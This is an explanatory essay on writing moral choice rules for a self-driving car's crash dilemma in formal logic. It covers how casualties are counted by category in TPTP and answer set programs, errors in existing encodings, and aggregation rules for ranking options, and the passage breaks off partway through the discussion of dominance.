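# Writing moral choice rules in formal logic: counting deaths by category, and how such rules go wrong

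## What a formal moral choice rule is

A formal moral choice rule is a rule for choosing between harmful options, written in a language with exact rules of meaning so that a computer can derive its consequences. This makes it what computer scientists call a formal specification, an exact statement of what a system must do. Ordinary moral advice, such as "avoid hurting people", leaves the reader to decide who counts as a person, what to do when every option hurts someone, and whether several small harms outweigh a large one. Whoever writes a formal rule must settle these questions in advance or leave a gap that others can find.

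Rules of this kind belong to machine ethics, which Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, define as the study of ethical reasoning by computational systems. It covers what machines themselves do, rather than what people do with them. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether the field has a consistent subject. On a weak reading, "having an ethics" requires so little of a machine that the phrase seems unjustified, and on a strong reading it describes artificial moral agents that may not yet exist. This is a fair concern about what to call the machine, but a rule for choosing between deaths can be good or bad regardless.

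*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor, gives a classification that the field still uses. Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design. Examples are a cash machine that checks the available funds and pays out the right amount, and a warning device that alerts a pilot that the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction, where Isaac Asimov's robots consult three laws before they act. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and the prime example is a normal adult human.

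A formal moral choice rule is what an explicit ethical agent reasons with. An implicit agent is ethical by design, like a car that brakes whenever something is in its way. A car that is an explicit agent represents its options, works out who would die under each, and applies a principle to the result. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because engineers could apply the rule in advance to every case they can think of and store the answers in a table for the car to look up. The engineers, rather than the car, would then have done the explicit reasoning about right and wrong.

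### The crash case

A self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it goes straight, it kills three adult pedestrians. If it swerves, it kills one adult passenger, one child passenger and two dogs in the car. There is no third option, and both outcomes are certain.

Cases like this became familiar through MIT Media Lab's *Moral Machine*, a website where visitors choose the more acceptable of two outcomes in a driverless car's dilemma. The site launched on 23 June 2016 as a companion to a journal paper and crashed under the traffic half an hour later (Awad and Dsouza, *Inside the Moral Machine*). *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports almost 40 million decisions, which showed, among other things, strong preferences for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old.

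The site builds its scenarios from twenty characters, including a man, a woman, a boy, a girl, a dog and a cat, with up to five on each side. The car's brakes always fail suddenly, and death is the only harm. Twelve of the thirteen scenarios in a session each focus on one main contrast, such as pets against humans or younger against older people. The other scenario is completely random, and a mixture like the crash case could appear only there. The mixture makes the case useful because the number of people, the age of the victims and the presence of animals do not all favor the same choice.

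### Axioms, derivations and sorts

An axiom is a statement that one accepts without proof and reasons from. Here is a candidate for the crash case, first in English and then in symbols:

If an option kills more humans than some other option does, it is impermissible.

∀a ∀b (humans(a) > humans(b) → impermissible(a))

The sign ∀ means "for every", the arrow means "if … then", and *humans(a)* stands for the number of humans who die if the car takes option *a*. A derivation is a chain of steps from axioms and facts to a conclusion, where each step follows a fixed rule of inference. The axiom, together with *humans(straight) = 3* and *humans(swerve) = 2*, implies that going straight is impermissible. Deriving this conclusion takes no moral judgement, because all of the judgement went into choosing the axiom and deciding to count humans.

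The axiom does not yet settle whether swerving is permissible, because it gives one way for an option to be impermissible and leaves open whether there are others. The conclusion that swerving is permissible requires "exactly when" in place of "if". The revised axiom is a stronger moral claim, since it implies that nothing besides the number of dead humans can make an option wrong.

The letters *a* and *b* stand for options, not people or dogs. Logicians enforce this with sorts (also called types), which are declared kinds of thing that determine which symbols can apply to what. Given the sorts *option* and *person*, "the number of humans who die if the car takes the child" is ill-formed rather than false, and the computer rejects it. Large bodies of formal knowledge depend on such restrictions. *Converting the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology to Typed First-order Form* (2023) deals with a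 collection of about 80,000 logical statements about the world in which every relation has type restrictions on its arguments. In a moral rule, declaring what a symbol applies to can carry a value judgement. If the symbol for dying is declared to apply only to persons, the two dogs can never be counted among the dead.

Two kinds of program can automate this reasoning. One, a theorem prover, searches for a proof that a statement follows from given axioms. It could confirm the conclusion about going straight, but a person can do that unaided. It is more useful for general claims, such as the claim that under the "exactly when" version at least one of two options is always permissible, however many people stand on either side.

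A model checker takes a description of a system that changes over time and examines every state the system can reach to see whether some property holds. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, gives the typical property that if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the intersection. It is easy to leave out "before the intersection" when translating this rule into logic. If a programmer writes only "whenever the light is red, the car is stationary at that moment or some later one", a car that drives through the red light and parks an hour later passes the check.

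### Four layers of a rule

A complete choice rule contains four different things, and arguments about machine morality often go wrong because people run them together.

1. The facts of the case. Who would die under each option, and what is each of them: adult or child, passenger or pedestrian, human or dog?
2. The casualty count. How many individuals in each category die if the car takes a given option? A category is a class by which the rule tells casualties apart.
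3. The ranking. Given the counts, which option is worse? The part of the rule that answers this is its aggregation rule.
4. The command. Given the ranking, what must the car do, what may it do and what must it not do?

In the crash case the facts support several counts:

| Who dies | Straight ahead | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 3 | 1 |
| Children | 0 | 1 |
| Dogs | 0 | 2 |
| All humans | 3 | 2 |
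| All humans and dogs | 3 | 4 |

Suppose two people agree on every fact and also agree that fewer deaths are better. One counts only humans and concludes that swerving is better, because it kills two humans while going straight kills three. The other counts every creature and concludes that going straight is better, because it kills three creatures while swerving kills four. They disagree only about the second layer. If a third person thinks that preventing a child's death should take priority over preventing any number of adult deaths, she disagrees with the other two about the third layer, and better counting will not resolve that disagreement.

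People most easily overlook the step from ranking outcomes to commanding an action. "Swerving is the less bad outcome" compares two outcomes but is not an instruction to swerve. Someone can accept the comparison and still hold that a car must never steer its own passengers to their deaths, or that it may take either course when both are terrible. Logicians express obligations and permissions in a separate logic, called deontic logic. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Ghosh and Smith that classifies each action of an autonomous system as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then runs a model checker over the result, with an uncrewed aircraft as the test case.

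### Why people want the rule written down

The main attraction of an explicit rule is that people can read it. Designers cannot foresee the ethics of every situation a machine will meet, so, as Dennis and Fisher explain, there is pressure to let it make ethical decisions while it is running. Such a machine is not a full moral agent, and whoever builds or deploys it is responsible for making sure that it reasons well. If its priorities are written down, the people affected can read them and agree or object. Systems that learn their judgements from data give people much less to inspect. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) gives the example of Delphi, which learned to make moral judgements from a collection of human decisions, and criticises such approaches because they often cannot explain their decisions.

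An explicit rule is also easy to change. Including the dogs in the crash case requires editing only the count, not the ranking or the command. A trained network has no separate count to edit, so changing it means retraining it, which may also alter its other behavior.

Formal rules also make proof possible. Awad and Dsouza watched Moral Machine users make up rules as they went along, some simple ("the car should minimize harm") and some in ranked lists, and saw each new scenario upset the rules formed on earlier ones. These players were testing their principles by hand, one case at a time. With a formal rule, a program can search for the awkward scenario, or prove that a given kind of awkward scenario cannot arise. Dennis and Fisher add that rules written in symbols are generally easier to check than learned behaviour, because programmers have long experience of verifying symbolic programs.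 Verification shows that a system conforms to its specification, while checking that the specification is what people wanted is a separate job, called validation. Moor expects a benefit even if no robot results, since having to program an abstract idea does much to refine it.

Olson (2026) observes in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that many projects in machine ethics encode human moral intuition as axioms on actions, such as "do not harm", and that this ignores the agent's purpose in acting. The approach also assumes that people can list their moral intuitions, which is doubtful. A rule based only on casualty counts necessarily ignores the agent's purpose, because the counts do not include the reason for a swerve.

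### Whether the dilemma has to be realistic

Many engineers think moral choice rules are beside the point because real cars will hardly ever face the choices these rules cover. Awad and Dsouza quote one machine learning researcher who said the trolley problem "wasn't critical even for trolleys". The trolley problem is a family of philosophers' cases in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it, or stops it in some other way, at the cost of one life.

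Awad and colleagues answer that guidelines for dilemmas do not depend on how often the dilemmas occur, and that people need to agree on them beforehand in any case. That seems right about the content of the guidelines, but frequency surely affects how much effort they deserve. Azim Shariff, who co-wrote the survey, gave a better answer in remarks that Inside Science published. He said that a car's position in its lane will cause no visible dilemma most of the time, but over millions or billions of such situations, either more cyclists or more passengers will die. He calls this the statistical trolley problem.

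*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) gives the most careful reply to critics of trolley cases, and it accepts their factual claims. The critics argue that trolley cases are irrelevant to the values a vehicle's software should reflect, because those cases bear on dilemmas in which somebody must come to harm, and automated vehicles will not meet such dilemmas. The usual response is to offer a plausible counterexample, such as a bus that swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. Keeling reports the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's objection to this response, which is that a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in such a dilemma, and a car fast enough to be in one is unlikely to have the control to choose.

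Keeling grants Himmelreich's point but argues that the conclusion follows only with a further premise, that a kind of case is relevant only if cars will actually encounter it. He rejects this premise by comparison with the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of an ideal gas. No ideal gas exists, since its particles would have to take up no space and collide without any loss of kinetic energy, but the law describes real gases well over a broad range of conditions. Similarly, an idealised dilemma can isolate how one property of an act affects whether the act is permissible.

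Keeling uses an imagined crash to test the principle that avoiding harm is all that matters. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a nearby car brakes, the skid will kill the pedestrians. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the skid. If avoiding harm is all that matters, the car must hit the motorcyclist. Keeling assumes that braking is permissible, and anyone who agrees must reject the principle, even if such a crash never happens.

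The gas comparison is the weaker part of the reply. Physicists trust the gas law because they have measured real gases, but nobody has an instrument for measuring permissibility, so the step from ideal moral cases to messy real ones remains, in Keeling's words, a "not unreasonable hope". The motorcyclist example works without the comparison, because one counterexample is enough to refute a rule that is meant to hold in every case. Formal rules are of this kind, since the ∀ at the front of the axiom covers every case that can be described in the rule's vocabulary. Anyone who wants to exclude far-fetched cases must write the exclusion into the rule as a condition, where others can examine it.

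Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, presses a different complaint. An automated car does not make one choice with known results. It makes a long sequence of choices on incomplete information, weighing probabilities at each step, and the tidy dilemma misdescribes its situation from the start. Keeling answers an objection of this type with the standard theory of decision under risk. Let ω₁, …, ωₙ be the ways the world might be, cr(ωᵢ) the car's degree of belief in each, and u(xᵢ) the moral value of the outcome xᵢ that an action would have there. The best-known decision rule picks the action with the highest value of

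cr(ω₁)u(x₁) + … + cr(ωₙ)u(xₙ).

Uncertainty enters through the probabilities, cr. Trolley cases are about u, the value of each outcome, which has to be settled before it can be multiplied by those probabilities. This approach works well for rules that give each outcome a number. But if a rule puts preventing one child's death ahead of preventing any number of adult deaths, it also has to specify whether a one-in-a-million risk to a child has the same priority. The crash case can't settle that, because its outcomes are certain.

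Keeling also concedes a limit on how formal choice rules can be used. Some philosophers have designed algorithms that take a crash dilemma as input and return the permissible actions. He thinks cars cannot deliberate in this way, because they will not know for certain how many people are involved and because engineers mostly build their decision software from trained networks without explicit rules. He calls this objection decisive against that use of trolley cases. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, similarly holds that people who use such dilemmas to validate decision algorithms misunderstand what thought experiments are for, though he allows that the dilemmas have appropriate uses in machine ethics. Keeling still relies on the older distinction between a decision procedure, which is a method of deliberating, and a criterion of rightness, which explains why an action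 is right or wrong. Engineers, philosophers and the public can debate the rule as a criterion while they design the car, without the car ever having to run it.

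## Describing and counting casualties in typed logic

A computer can't count the casualties of a crash until someone has specified what there is to count. Several of the decisions involved can change which option looks worse, so describing the crash and counting the casualties are already part of the ethics of a choice rule.

Many theorem provers read the language of TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), which the TPTP manual describes as a library of test problems for such programs. Sutcliffe, Schulz and colleagues present the version that suits the crash case in *The TPTP Typed First-order Form with Arithmetic*. In first-order logic, a variable can stand for a thing, such as a person or an option, but not for a set of things. The typed form adds sorts, and the arithmetic adds numbers and symbols for summing and comparing them.

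### The crash case, line by line

Every line has the form `tff(name, role, content)`, where the name is only a label. The role `type` introduces a symbol, and the role `axiom` introduces an axiom. The specification begins with sorts, options and individuals:

```
tff(option_type, type, option: $tType ).
tff(individual_type, type, individual: $tType ).
tff(straight_type, type, straight: option ).
tff(swerve_type, type, swerve: option ).
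tff(ann_type, type, ann: individual ).
```

`$tType` marks a new sort. Six more lines like the last one declare Bea and Cass, who are crossing the road with Ann; Dee, the adult passenger; Eve, the child passenger; and the dogs, Fido and Rex. Next come the categories, the relation between victims and options, and the count:

```
tff(adult_type, type, adult: individual > $o ).
tff(dies_type, type, dies: ( individual * option ) > $o ).
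tff(human_deaths_type, type, human_deaths: option > $int ).
```

`$o` is the sort of truth values, so `adult` takes an individual and gives true or false. Similar lines declare `child`, `dog`, `human` and `passenger`. The formula `dies(ann,straight)` means that Ann dies if the car goes straight, and `human_deaths` gives an integer for each option.

Because `human_deaths` is a function, it has exactly one value for each option, so two different death tolls for the same option would be a contradiction that a prover can find. A relation doesn't guarantee this. A short example on the TPTP site, about a dog that bites a man, puts the number inside a relation, `bit(hercules,jon,2)`, and nothing in that format prevents another line from also asserting `bit(hercules,jon,3)`.

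Now the facts:

```
tff(straight_victims, axiom,
    ! [X: individual] :
      ( dies(X,straight) <=> ( X = ann | X = bea | X = cass ) ) ).
```

tff(humans, axiom,
    ! [X: individual] :
      ( human(X) <=> ( adult(X) | child(X) ) ) ).
```

The exclamation mark is the keyboard version of ∀, `<=>` means "exactly when", and the vertical bar means "or". Under the first axiom, the individuals who die if the car goes straight are exactly Ann, Bea and Cass. Similar axioms list the four victims of swerving and the members of each category. The second axiom will cause trouble if someone's age is unknown, even though it looks like an ordinary definition.

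The categories `child` and `passenger` are predicates rather than sorts because Sutcliffe and colleagues require different sorts to have no members in common, and the language has no subtypes. If both were sorts, no child could be a passenger. Every sort must also have at least one member, so a specification with a sort for dogs could not describe a crash without dogs.

An author who wants separate sorts anyway has to connect them. Another example on the TPTP site has sorts for cats, dogs and animals, with functions such as `dog_to_animal` that convert members of one sort into members of another. This works, but unless an axiom rules it out, `dog_to_animal` could convert Fido and Rex into the same animal, and two dead dogs would count as one dead animal.

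### Counting without sets

The specification still has no way to work out `human_deaths`. First-order logic can express a fixed number, though clumsily. "At least three humans die if the car goes straight" becomes "there are humans x, y and z who all die if the car goes straight, and x ≠ y, x ≠ z and y ≠ z". "At least n" needs n variables and n(n − 1)/2 inequalities, so "at least seven" needs twenty-one inequalities. Each number also needs its own formula. A choice rule has to compare deaths between options, but no single first-order formula built from `human` and `dies` expresses "more humans die under this option than under that one" for crashes of every size. Arithmetic doesn't help directly, because `$sum` adds exactly two numbers and can't run over everyone in a sort.

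One way round is to give each individual a 1 if their death counts and a 0 if it doesn't, and then add these numbers up name by name. With `tally` declared as a function from an individual and an option to an integer, and `~` for "not", the axioms are:

```
tff(counted, axiom,
    ! [X: individual,D: option] :
      ( ( human(X) & dies(X,D) ) => tally(X,D) = 1 ) ).

tff(not_counted, axiom,
    ! [X: individual,D: option] :
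      ( ~ ( human(X) & dies(X,D) ) => tally(X,D) = 0 ) ).

tff(total, axiom,
    ! [D: option] :
      human_deaths(D) =
      $sum(tally(ann,D),$sum(tally(bea,D),$sum(tally(cass,D),
      $sum(tally(dee,D),$sum(tally(eve,D),
      $sum(tally(fido,D),tally(rex,D))))))) ).
```

An extended version of the TPTP language has an if-then-else symbol, `$ite`, which could merge the first two axioms into one. The third axiom is a bigger problem because it lists everyone by name, so each new crash needs a new sum.

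Answer set programming avoids the long sum. A program in this style consists of facts and if-then rules, and a solver computes the sets of conclusions that fit them. Its usual input language has aggregates, which are expressions that collect values over many individuals at once:

```
deaths(D,N) :- option(D), N = #count { X : human(X), dies(X,D) }.
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and the braces collect every human X who dies under option D. The rule works unchanged for the next crash. The `#sum` aggregate would suit a rule that gives some deaths more weight than others. To add 1 for each dead human, the correct form is `#sum { 1,X : human(X), dies(X,D) }`. The braces form a set, and the name next to each 1 keeps the entries separate. If an author leaves out the name and writes `#sum { 1 : human(X), dies(X,D) }`, the set contains the number 1 at most once, so the sum is 1 for going straight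 and 1 for swerving.

A published program has a similar gap. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, quote a rule from an earlier program by Pereira and Saptawijaya for the case where someone diverts the trolley onto a side track. The rule derives `kill(1)` if X is human, X is on the side track and the trolley turns. With three people on the side track, the program derives `kill(1)` three times, which has the same effect as deriving it once. The rule is correct for its intended case, which has one person on the side track. Berreby and colleagues avoid counting in their own program by sorting the people into groups and entering the size of each group as a fact: five on the main track, one on the side track and one on the bridge. The accuracy of these sizes depends on the person who enters them, because the program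 has no individual members to count.

Higher-order logic removes the original obstacle, since its variables can stand for sets. There an author can define the size of a finite set once and for all. The empty set has size 0, and adding a new member to a set of size n gives a set of size n + 1. The casualty count is then the size of the set of humans who die under the option:

human_deaths(D) = card({X : human(X) ∧ dies(X, D)})

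Kaliszyk and Rabe's *TH1* presents a TPTP higher-order language with polymorphism, so one definition can serve many types, and the same `card` would count people, dogs or options. The formula is much closer to the English than the long sum. However, proofs are harder to find, because a prover may have to find sets as well as individuals.

### Different names, and nobody missing

All three methods require that different names denote different individuals and that the list include everyone who matters. People make both assumptions without noticing.

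In ordinary first-order logic, the specification so far allows Ann and Bea to be the same person, who might be in the data twice because two cameras recorded her. It also allows Ann to be Fido. If all seven names may denote one creature, the long sum for going straight can come to anything from three to seven, because each name that also denotes Ann adds another 1. Set cardinality has the opposite problem, because the set containing Ann, Bea and Cass has at most three members, and only one if all three names denote the same woman. With either method, the prover can't show which option kills more humans.

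The remedy is a list of inequalities, for which Sutcliffe (2025) describes a TPTP shorthand in *$distinct and $universe*. The expression `$distinct(ann,bea,cass)` means that Ann isn't Bea, Ann isn't Cass and Bea isn't Cass. For all seven names in the crash, one such expression replaces twenty-one inequalities. Answer set programs don't need this line, because their usual semantics treats different names as different individuals. But if two cameras record the same pedestrian under different names, the solver will count that person twice.

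The second assumption, that going straight kills nobody besides Ann, Bea and Cass, is hidden in the double arrow ("exactly when") of the axiom about who dies. Suppose a more cautious author states only what the camera reported, that these three die if the car goes straight and the passengers and dogs don't. Now there may be a fourth pedestrian, Gus, behind a parked van. The long sum still comes to three, since it adds only the listed names. A prover can validly prove `human_deaths(straight) = 3`, but the symbol no longer stands for the number of humans who die. The definition by sets works better here, because it allows a proof that at least three humans die but no proof that exactly three do. An answer set solver gives three, because it treats whatever it can't derive as false, and it can't derive that Gus exists. A designer would surely prefer a missing proof to a wrong number, but a car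 with a second to act might need the number.

An author who is sure the list is complete can close it with an axiom that every individual is Ann, or Bea, or Cass, and so on. Claessen and Sutcliffe use such a list in *TPTP Format for Finite Models* to describe the example worlds that a program finds. In March 2025, Sutcliffe proposed a shorthand for it, `$universe`. There was "not an overwhelming positive response", according to a reply on the TPTP World mailing list nine days later.

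### The Deathly Dilemma

*The Deathly Dilemma*, on the TPTP website, outlines a project on self-driving cars that can go straight or swerve. The scenarios include passengers, pedestrians, barriers, and crossings with or without lights. The project describes each life in seven dimensions: type, age, gender, pregnancy, health, social status and lawfulness. It has two models of the choice, one in logic and one that scores each group of lives and predicts that the higher-scoring group survives.

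Users develop the logical model iteratively. They first work through the scenarios themselves, recording their choices and reasons. They then encode the scenario, the axioms that calculate the deaths, and the axioms that express their morality. Next, they set up the theorem prover Vampire for arithmetic and question answering, conjecture what the car should do, run the prover and, in the outline's words, "be surprised". They then adjust the morality axioms and repeat the process.

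Question answering makes a prover useful for choosing. An ordinary proof might establish only that the car takes some decision. A prover with question answering also reports which decision made the proof work, for example `swerve`. TPTP's *The Lessons* lists six provers for typed logic with arithmetic and two for question answering, and only Vampire is on both lists.

TPTP's *The Encoding* divides the logic into scenario axioms, background axioms and morality axioms, so counting casualties is separate from the ethical rules. The project chose the typed first-order and typed higher-order forms, and had not yet used modalities (expressions such as "it is necessary to swerve"). Benzmüller and Sutcliffe (2019) also brought the general subject to a workshop on the challenges and applications of automated reasoning, in *Explicit Normative Reasoning and Machine Ethics*.

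TPTP's *Background Axioms* contains the arithmetic. It represents casualties as numbers in slots, with no individuals. The function `man` has seven slots, for plain, large, elderly, doctor, executive, athlete and boy. `woman` has eight, with a girl in place of the boy and an extra slot for pregnant women. `nosex` has three, for homeless people, criminals and babies, and `animal` has two, for dogs and cats. These are the twenty characters of the Moral Machine website. A scenario consists of a decision and three groups of deaths: law-abiding pedestrians, law-flouting pedestrians and passengers. The axioms use these to calculate more than a dozen totals for each decision, including men, women, children, all humans, all animals and all deaths.

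Without individuals, there is no need to assume that different names refer to different people or that the list of people is complete. The same two assumptions still matter for the options. One axiom states that `straight` and `swerve` are different, and another that the car takes at most one decision. Two more axioms are commented out with percent signs, so provers ignore them. One states that these are the only decisions, and a comment above it reads "Cannot force a decision!" The other states that the car must take one of them. Proving that the car doesn't go straight therefore doesn't prove that it swerves.

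The file has a worse problem in how it counts children. If the three pedestrians are law-abiding, the entry for the women who die when the car goes straight is `woman(3,0,0,0,0,0,0,0)`, meaning three plain women.

1. One axiom makes `woman` the sum of its slots, so this entry equals 3.
2. By the same axiom, `woman(2,0,0,0,0,0,1,0)`, two plain women and a girl, also equals 3. In logic equal things can replace each other anywhere, so the scenario with three women is also the scenario with two women and a girl.
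3. The axiom for `children_deaths` reads the number of girls from the seventh slot. It gives 0 children for the first description and 1 for the second, and so 0 = 1.

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Given these axioms and any scenario in this format, a prover could prove both that the car should swerve and that it should go straight. It might not derive the contradiction for a while, since a proof that doesn't involve children can be completed without it, but it could do so at any time. The fix is to make `woman(…)` a record with no numerical value and put the total in a separate function.

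This makes the project's loop look a little too quick. When Vampire gives a surprising answer, the next step in the outline is to adjust the morality, but the fault may be in the arithmetic, or there may be no fault. Someone who finds that her axioms imply something unwelcome can sometimes reasonably keep the axioms and change her mind about the case. *The Lessons* acknowledges that morals are hard to know, formalise, encode and predict, and illustrates the first difficulty by asking how anyone would choose ten commandments.

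### Who counts, and how often

Deleting `human(X) &` in two places is enough to make the long sum count the dogs as well as the humans, and a rule that minimizes deaths then favors going straight instead of swerving. Both versions are well-formed, and a theorem prover will derive either result.

Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, propose a file format for ethical theories, so that a machine can reason with the theory its owner holds. Their summary of four theories explicitly lists each theory's "patients", the beings whose interests matter. These are humans for utilitarianism, egoism and Kantianism, and all life for a Christian version of divine command theory.

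Making this an explicit entry is good, but the entries themselves are open to argument. Many utilitarians count animals, and Jeremy Bentham, who founded the modern theory, asked whether animals can suffer. "All life", taken literally, includes plants. An owner who picks "utilitarianism" from a menu might never learn that someone else had defined it to exclude animals, including her dogs.

Double counting is an easier mistake to make, and no moral theory motivates it. An author might add separate totals for adults, children and passengers to cover everybody, and so count a child passenger twice.

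| Category | Straight ahead | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 3 | 1 |
| Children | 0 | 1 |
| Passengers (human) | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 |

The sum covers everybody, but it counts Dee twice, as an adult and as a passenger, and Eve twice, as a child and as a passenger. Swerving therefore scores four, although it kills two humans. The human count favored swerving, but this sum favors going straight, only because passengers belong to more categories than pedestrians do. If the author had also added a category for pedestrians, going straight would score six and swerving four, so the sum would favor swerving again.

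The standard correction subtracts the overlaps. For any three categories A, C and P,

|A ∪ C ∪ P| = |A| + |C| + |P| − |A ∩ C| − |A ∩ P| − |C ∩ P| + |A ∩ C ∩ P|,

where the bars stand for the number of members, ∪ joins categories and ∩ picks out what they share. For swerving this gives 1 + 1 + 2 − 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. Counting individuals who are adults *or* children *or* passengers gives the same answer with less work, and is one reason to keep individuals in the specification.

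The axioms in TPTP's background file contain this error on a smaller scale. They add the number of women to the number of children to get the total for women and children. But a girl occupies a slot in `woman`, so she is counted in both numbers, while a boy is counted only as a child. Even with the contradiction repaired, the total killed would be three for going straight and also three for swerving, though only Dee and Eve are in the car. Someone who wrote "save women and children" as a morality axiom would get a tie, and would probably look for the cause in that axiom rather than in the counting.

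### Attributes nobody saw

Suppose that the camera registers a third pedestrian, Cass, but not her age. The axiom that defines humans as adults or children then prevents a correct count. In an answer set program with the same definition, Cass is neither an adult nor a child, because no fact states that she is either, so she isn't human. The program counts two human deaths for going straight and two for swerving, and reports a tie. In first-order logic, the prover can't establish whether Cass adds 1 or 0 to the sum, so the total could be two or three.

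That fault is easy to repair. If the author records separately that Cass is human, the count returns to three against two whatever her age. But a rule that mentions children still depends on her age, and if her age is unseen, the default value can change who dies. Suppose a rule compares the number of dead children first, and the number of dead humans only if the children are tied. If Cass is an adult, going straight kills no children and swerving kills one, so the car goes straight. If Cass is a child, each option kills one child, so the car swerves to kill two humans rather than three.

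A programmer may not notice that this is a decision. Many programs need some value in the field, and "adult" seems natural because most pedestrians are adults. That guess is defensible for Cass, but children whom the camera sees badly then lose the protection the rule was meant to give them. If the program assumes "child" instead, Eve loses her priority over the adults on the road whenever one of them is hard to see. The author could also run the rule once with each value and act only if the results agree. In this case they disagree, so the author needs a further rule. The scoring version of the Deathly Dilemma must also assign a number to "unknown and N/A cases", and that number will be higher or lower than the number for somebody else.

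TPTP's slots require a sex for every adult who isn't homeless or a criminal, and a law-abiding or law-flouting status for every pedestrian. The crash case specifies neither, so whoever encodes it has to make them up. Each woman also goes into exactly one slot, so a pregnant doctor must be entered as either pregnant or a doctor. Entering her as both would count her death twice. A pregnant woman adds one to the total, the same as any other woman, so the foetus isn't counted, although people disagree about whether it should be.

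Attributes that don't apply to some individuals raise a different difficulty. If the author declares `pregnant` for individuals in general, classical logic requires that Fido either is or isn't pregnant in every situation the specification can describe. TPTP's arithmetic treats division by zero in a similar way. As Sutcliffe and colleagues explain, the language doesn't specify the result, so the expression has a value but no axiom fixes it. For Fido the usual choice is "not pregnant". But dogs do get pregnant, so treating the attribute as inapplicable implies a moral opinion, that unborn puppies don't matter. Lawfulness is a clearer case of an attribute that doesn't apply to animals, but TPTP's format applies it to them anyway. The format includes a total for the deaths of law-flouting animals, so it records a dog that crosses with a jaywalking owner as having broken the law.

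### What a type checker catches

A type checker is a program that compares every formula with the declarations before any reasoning starts. Sutcliffe and colleagues give the conditions. The arguments of each symbol must have the sorts that its declaration requires, and both sides of an equation must have the same sort. For the crash case, this separates the slips as follows:

| What the author writes | Result |
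|---|---|
| `dies(straight,ann)` | Rejected: the arguments are the wrong way round |
| `ann = straight` | Rejected: a person can't equal an option |
| `$sum(adult(ann),1)` | Rejected: "true" plus one is not a number |
| `human_deaths(straight) = -3` | Accepted |
| The long sum without `human(X) &` | Accepted |
| Adults plus children plus passengers | Accepted |

These rejections are useful because they can catch typos. Typed problems in the TPTP library declare every sort, which Sutcliffe and colleagues say provides "a typo check". The background axioms of the Deathly Dilemma contain such a typo. In the sum for children, the variable for boys among the passengers is written `$BoyP` instead of `BoyP`. No symbol with that name is declared, so by the language's default rule `$BoyP` belongs to the general sort of individuals and can't be a term in a sum of integers. A type check should reject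 the line. Without one, the boy in the passenger seat could be left out of the count.

The type checker misses the errors that matter most for a choice rule. Adults, children, passengers and dogs are different categories, but the number of each has the sort `$int`, so the checker allows any of these numbers to be added together. It also accepts −3 deaths, because −3 is an integer. In a 2022 thread about natural numbers on the TPTP World list, one contributor suggested keeping `$int` and adding a condition on the variable. Such a condition rules out negative deaths only where the author remembers to write it, and the prover uses it as an axiom but the type checker doesn't enforce it.

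Richer type systems can catch more errors. *The Dependently Typed Higher-Order Form for the TPTP World* (Ranalter, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2025) extends the TPTP languages with dependent types, which are types that can depend on values. An author could then declare a type of casualties for each option, and the checker could reject a total for going straight that includes a victim of swerving. Type checking may then require proofs. The checker would still accept a total that includes Dee twice, because she is a casualty of swerving both times, and it would accept a child whom the camera had recorded as an adult.

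## Turning counts into a ranking

After the deaths are counted, an aggregation rule ranks the options. Let A(x), C(x) and D(x) be the numbers of adults, children and dogs that die under option x. In the crash case, going straight gives A = 3, C = 0 and D = 0, while swerving gives A = 1, C = 1 and D = 2. Five common rules, each a line or two long, together produce every possible answer in this case: straight, swerve, a tie and no verdict. Most of the rules add deaths together at some point, which some philosophers reject in principle.

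### Five rules for the same crash

The simplest rule minimizes total human deaths:

T(x) = A(x) + C(x), and the option with the smaller T is better.

Going straight scores 3 and swerving scores 2, so swerving is better. An adult's death and a child's death count equally in this formula, and the dogs are not counted.

A weighted sum allows some deaths to count for more than others. Suppose an adult's death costs 1, a child's death costs c and a dog's death costs 0:

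W(x) = A(x) + c·C(x), and the option with the smaller W is better.

The deaths from going straight have a total weight of 3, and those from swerving have a total weight of 1 + c. Going straight is better if c is more than 2, swerving is better if c is less than 2, and the options tie at 2. So someone who thinks a child's death is one and a half times as bad as an adult's should swerve, and someone who thinks it is three times as bad should go straight. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the ranking. If a dog's death has weight d instead of 0, the total for swerving becomes 1 + c + 2d. Then even a person who values adults and children equally should go straight if a dog's death is more than half as bad as a human's.

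Lexicographic priority compares options on the most important category and moves to the next category only to break a tie. With children first, the rule is:

x is better than y exactly when C(x) < C(y), or C(x) = C(y) and A(x) < A(y).

Dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter and then, if the first letters match, by the second. Going straight kills no children and swerving kills one, so going straight is better and the comparison stops before it reaches the adults. If adults are compared first, swerving is better. *Trolley Problem Notes* (2019) mentions German regulations with this structure, under which a self-driving car that must choose between a human death and damage to property must always choose the damage. Ranking one group of people above another is much more contentious than ranking people above property, which few people would object to, however much property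 is at stake.

Dominance compares the options category by category:

x is better than y exactly when A(x) ≤ A(y), C(x) ≤ C(y) and D(x) ≤ D(y), and at least one of these is a strict inequality.

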